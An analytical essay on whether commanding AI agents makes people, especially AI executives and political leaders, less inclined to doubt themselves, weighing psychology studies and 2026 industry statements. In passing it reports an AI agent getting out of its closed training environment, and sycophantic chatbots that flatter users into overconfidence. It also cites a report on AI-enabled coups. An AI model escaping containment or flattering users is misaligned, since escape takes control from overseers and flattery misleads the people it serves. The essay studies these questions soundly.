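Fernandes and colleagues asked people how they had used ChatGPT. About 59% relied on it heavily, 22% used it to check their own answers, and 13% described it as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this". These differences had no clear effect on how accurately people judged their scores, but none of these uses is much like being in charge of a workforce.

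For a direct test, researchers could randomly assign people to do a job themselves, do it with a chatbot's help, or hand it to a team of AI agents. They could then ask participants how able they felt to influence other people, and measure how much weight they gave a human adviser on an unrelated question, such as the value of coins in a jar. The question must be unrelated because people with capable agents may have good reason to feel confident about the job itself. If they also became less willing to take advice about the coins, using the agents would have given them unwarranted confidence.

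## Whether the findings apply to those who command AI

People who direct hundreds of AI agents, or who run the companies that make them, might be the least inclined of anyone to doubt themselves. The argument for expecting this makes five claims:

- Directing capable AI feels like having power.
- Feeling powerful makes people doubt themselves less.
- AI takes over the work of staff who might have objected.
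- AI models tend to agree with whoever is using them.
- Confident people are more likely to seek these positions.

The claims about feeling powerful depend on each other, because the effects of that feeling are relevant only if directing AI makes people feel powerful. Each of the other claims describes something that could reduce self-doubt on its own, so the argument could survive if one of them were false.

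### Does directing AI feel like power?

A person with good AI agents can get a lot done without persuading, paying or waiting for anybody. That expands her means and gives her personal power, but most of the experiments were about power over other people. Their findings apply to her only if personal power has similar effects.

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, compared the two kinds of power in an experiment and a large field study. Both had similar effects on people's readiness to act but opposite effects on stereotyping. They attributed the difference to social power tying people to others, while personal power makes them independent. If they are right, someone with a team of AI agents might be as ready to act as any boss but more likely to judge people by stereotypes.

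Diederik Stapel, one of the three, fabricated data in other papers. *Retraction of “The Secret Life of Emotions”*, a notice in *Psychological Science*, withdrew two of them. It also reported that the committee investigating Stapel had found no evidence of fraud in the 2009 paper, which therefore has not been retracted.

Its results have held up less well. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people instead of 113. Social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were much smaller. The effects on readiness to act did not replicate. Lammers and Stoker replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the results largely supported theirs. They blamed the weaker results on an unreliable measure of stereotyping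 and a change in the instructions. They also counted the similar readiness to act under both kinds of power as a success, but this would also happen if neither had any effect.

Leach and colleagues pooled the 2009 experiment with newer data and added comparisons with ordinary events, such as a shopping trip. People who remembered being free of others' control didn't feel reliably more influential than people who remembered an ordinary event. In a separate survey of 266 students, those who felt more able to influence others also felt more in control of their own lives, but the correlation was only 0.21. The link was strongest among students who had little of either feeling and mostly disappeared among those who had a lot.

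This suggests that AI agents could make a big difference to the owner of a small firm who used to depend on an unreliable programmer, and less difference to an executive who was already independent. But we can learn little from students about people who have nobody above them. Leach and colleagues mention some evidence that influence over others does bring more autonomy at the very top of an organisation.

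It's also unclear how someone who directs agents would answer the usual questions about power. The survey asked students whether they could get others to do what they wanted. A person who directs two hundred obedient agents but has little influence over people might say yes or no, depending on whether she counts the agents. Researchers would have to ask about people and machines separately.

### When everyone has the same AI

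Social power is asymmetric, so a tool that helps everyone equally can increase everyone's personal power without giving anyone more control over others. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter raising the rent, and his tenant asks the same chatbot whether the increase is legal. Both can now do something they would once have needed a lawyer for. If the increase is illegal, the landlord has less power over his tenant than before, even though he has become more capable.

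Some people do gain social power from AI, because they control something that others need. The company that runs the chatbot can raise its price or cut off the landlord's account. An employer whose AI agents can do his staff's work depends less on his staff, who still need their wages. The heads of AI companies also have models that nobody else can use. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that the leading companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release.

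The experiments on social power are therefore more relevant to a few company heads, officials and large employers than to the public. An ordinary user might still feel powerful, since people don't always feel as powerful or powerless as they are, but the feeling may fade once her competitors have the same agents.

### From feeling powerful to doubting less

See and colleagues found that people who felt powerful gave advice less weight, but many other effects of feeling powerful have shrunk or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments. Even if this effect is real, directing AI might not change people much. Wei and Jiao found a correlation of 0.23 between felt power and approach behaviour. Suppose the correlation between felt power and lower self-doubt is equally strong, and exists entirely because feeling powerful reduces self-doubt. If directing AI raised a person's sense of power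 by half a standard deviation, it would then reduce their self-doubt by about 0.5 × 0.23, or 0.12 standard deviations.

The effect could be larger if independence is what makes people confident, because AI agents give people independence even when they give them no power over anyone. Leach and colleagues cite older research that links control over one's own life with confidence and decisiveness. They point out that researchers credit power over others with similar effects, usually after comparing powerful people with powerless ones. Powerless people often lack control over their own lives too, so these comparisons can't show whether the effects come from power over others or from independence.

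On the other hand, a person may feel powerful and incompetent at once. Fast and colleagues found that power didn't lead people to make overconfident decisions when they felt incompetent in the area where they had power. Someone whose agents write much better code than she could may be well aware that they do. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT thought they had done slightly worse than it would have done alone.

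A founder who uses AI may also be right to doubt herself less. If her product decisions used to succeed 50% of the time and now succeed 70% of the time with AI, she ought to be more confident in them. The danger is that she also becomes more confident in judgments the AI hasn't improved, such as whether her employees trust her.

### Staff who can refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report of the same name by the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. The report warns that leaders could one day replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them.

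A refusal is hard to overlook, so it can make a leader doubt a plan. Suppose a bad plan needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing because it is bad. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The leader is then much less likely to learn that anything is wrong, even though each person is as willing to refuse as before.

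An AI model can refuse too, but fifty copies of one model are a poor substitute for fifty people, because the copies will probably all object or all go along with the plan.

AI companies have automated more of their own work than most organisations, and their staff still raise objections. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Yet workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked the American government two months earlier to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). An engineer who no longer writes much code can still tell her boss that a model is dangerous. Objections will probably become rarer only when companies stop employing the people who raise them,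 or when those people no longer know enough about the work to notice a problem.

In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, say they don't want to automate everyone's work. They expect AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its researchers, but they want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Some people could then still object, depending on how many take part in the decision.

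Governments had made less progress by 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) found that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme, had saved little and had few successes, though many on the American left had feared it would replace civil servants with bots.

### Asking for agreement or for criticism

Sycophantic chatbots made people surer of themselves in experiments, but leaders can ask a chatbot to argue against them. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking "should we think the complete opposite?" Even a sycophantic model will probably answer that by looking for reasons against his policy. But he still has to take those reasons seriously, and he may ask only about policies he already doubts.

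Other uses give a leader no chance of being contradicted. In November 2026 a photograph showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive", according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026). The aide was asking about tone, so even a very critical chatbot might not have commented on the speech's policies.

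It was also an aide who asked, not Burnham. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that officials may use chatbots to summarise a policy area or think up proposals without anyone outside noticing. If an adviser asks a chatbot to support a plan she knows the minister likes, he may hear the same flattery as before, with better arguments. Leaders who admit to using AI may also suffer politically. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reports that Kristersson's remarks caused a backlash. We therefore probably know only a small part of what governments ask chatbots.

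### The people who run AI companies

The evidence on other executives suggests that confident people may be more likely to become executives, though researchers haven't tracked them from before they were appointed. Founding an AI company might attract people who are even more confident, since it has meant spending enormous sums on ideas that many experts rejected.

*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the journalist Kevin Roose's portraits of three of these founders. Altman has an "unshakable belief" that models will keep improving as companies make them bigger. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was sceptical of this and lost ground to Altman and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. People who were sure about making models bigger therefore seem to have done better in the competition. But anyone equally sure of an idea that failed would have dropped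 out, so the winners' success doesn't show whether their confidence was justified.

Amodei is known for worrying about AI. According to VandeHei, he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American atomic bomb project and then tried to limit the bomb's use. But a person can think that AI may cause a catastrophe and still feel certain that he should be the one to build it. The fear may even make him more certain, if he thinks his competitors are reckless. Whether that certainty would be overplacement depends on how careful he and his competitors really are.

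Selection should matter much less for people who simply use AI agents, since they don't have to found a company or win an election to get them.

### Limits, pauses and handovers

AI company heads have recently said and done things that suggest doubt. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that leading AI companies give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees, with offices, badges and laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, while some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

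On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its closed training environment.

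OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to limit AI and to keep building it. The proposal expresses doubt about whether people can control very capable AI, but not about whether OpenAI should be making it.

Five days earlier, Mills had reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. In past remarks that Mills collected, Amodei said people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but keep making many others themselves, even if AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

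Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do a whole task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

It's hard to tell from this dispute who doubts himself more. A person who would let AI make a medical decision may be humble about human judgment or too sure of his company's product. Someone who insists that people stay in charge may distrust his own product or be too sure of people like himself.

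### Why public statements reveal little

Investors, regulators, voters, employees and rivals all hear what these executives say. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He had commercial interests too, since Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares fell below their offer price on the day he wrote. Mills reported in an earlier article that some AI leaders dislike talk of handing over decisions because they fear it will feed a political backlash. An executive could therefore call for human control even if he had no doubts.

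Suppose that 90% of executives with serious private doubts would propose limits on AI, and that 70% of executives without them would too, because that pleases regulators. If we start by assuming a 50% chance that an executive has doubts, hearing him propose limits should raise that chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, because people without doubts have less reason to take them. Pausing work on a company's best models is probably stronger evidence than a blog post. However, the claim that OpenAI's pause had a "real competitive cost" comes from OpenAI itself, and even a very confident executive might stop work after an escape to avoid being sued. Actions can also suggest a lack of doubt. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that a critic who welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas also pointed to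 Brockman's role as a major donor to a lobbying group that favours the AI industry.

Executives' private forecasts, with probabilities attached, would be much better evidence than either. Researchers could check how often the forecasts came true and whether the executives changed their minds when their staff disagreed.

### AI advisers for leaders whom people fear

AI could also make powerful people doubt themselves more. An article in Lawfare, a publication about national security law, describes an imagined Cuban missile crisis in which President Kennedy consults both his committee and a superintelligent AI adviser. The adviser would have no career to protect, so it could tell him what his officials were afraid to say.

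An AI system could also give a ruler information that hasn't passed through officials. If a ruler asks how many of his tanks work, officials at each rank may raise the number before passing it up. An AI system with access to every depot's repair records could count the broken tanks itself. This would fail if frightened mechanics had falsified the records, but inventing thousands of consistent repair records is harder than rounding up one figure. The system could also look for contradictions, such as a depot that reports no broken tanks but keeps ordering new engines.

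Leaders might also find advice from AI easier to accept. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people dismiss experts partly out of competitiveness, though the findings need replication. A finance minister may worry that a brilliant deputy wants his job, but he has no reason to worry that a chatbot does. He can also ask the chatbot very basic questions without looking ignorant in front of his staff.

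The main weakness of this idea is that people have to build and run the adviser. If a ruler has critics shot, the engineers who maintain his AI will be as frightened as his colonels, and they may train it to give him encouraging answers. Even a democratic leader can switch to a more agreeable model. AI advice should therefore help leaders who want the truth but can't get it from people more than it helps leaders whose own behavior makes people lie to them.

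A government could test whether an AI critic makes ministers' forecasts more accurate by giving a randomly chosen half of its ministers a critic with access to departmental records. All the ministers would forecast the cost and completion date of their projects, and the government would later compare the two groups' errors. It would have to stop ministers from changing the critic's instructions, or at least record when they did.

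### What "least inclined to doubt" would mean

The claim that people who gain the most capability from AI will doubt themselves least is much stronger than the claim that AI makes people more confident. The stronger claim compares people with one another, so testing it would require measuring each person's gain in capability and their self-doubt.

The people who gain the most power from AI may not end up with the most power. A beginner who can now write working software has gained a great deal, while a billionaire who already employed a thousand programmers may have gained little, though he can still do far more than the beginner. The argument about replacing staff applies to the billionaire but hardly at all to the beginner, who had no staff.

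A person who rarely doubts herself may have good reason to be confident. If the worry is bad decisions, researchers should therefore measure how far people's confidence exceeds their accuracy.

Even if people with more capability through AI tend to be more confident, most of those with the greatest capability may not be among the most confident people. Suppose that capability through AI and confidence both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.2. People in the top 1% for capability would then be more confident than about 70% of the population, on average, but only 3 or 4% of them would also be in the top 1% for confidence. That is several times more than chance would produce, but most people in the top 1% for confidence would still be outside the top 1% for capability, and some might not use AI at all.

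The Duke survey and the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues and by Parra-Moyano and colleagues all measured some form of overconfidence. But none ranked people by how much AI they command, so none tests the claim.

An AI company could run a better study, because it knows how many agents each customer uses. It could ask customers who direct one agent, ten agents or a thousand to forecast the same events and say how sure they are, then repeat this every few months as some added more agents. If the heaviest users were overconfident from the start, that would point to selection. If their confidence rose faster than their accuracy as they added agents, and customers who added none showed no such change, directing AI would be a more likely cause. The company should also include its own executives, though they may be the hardest to recruit.
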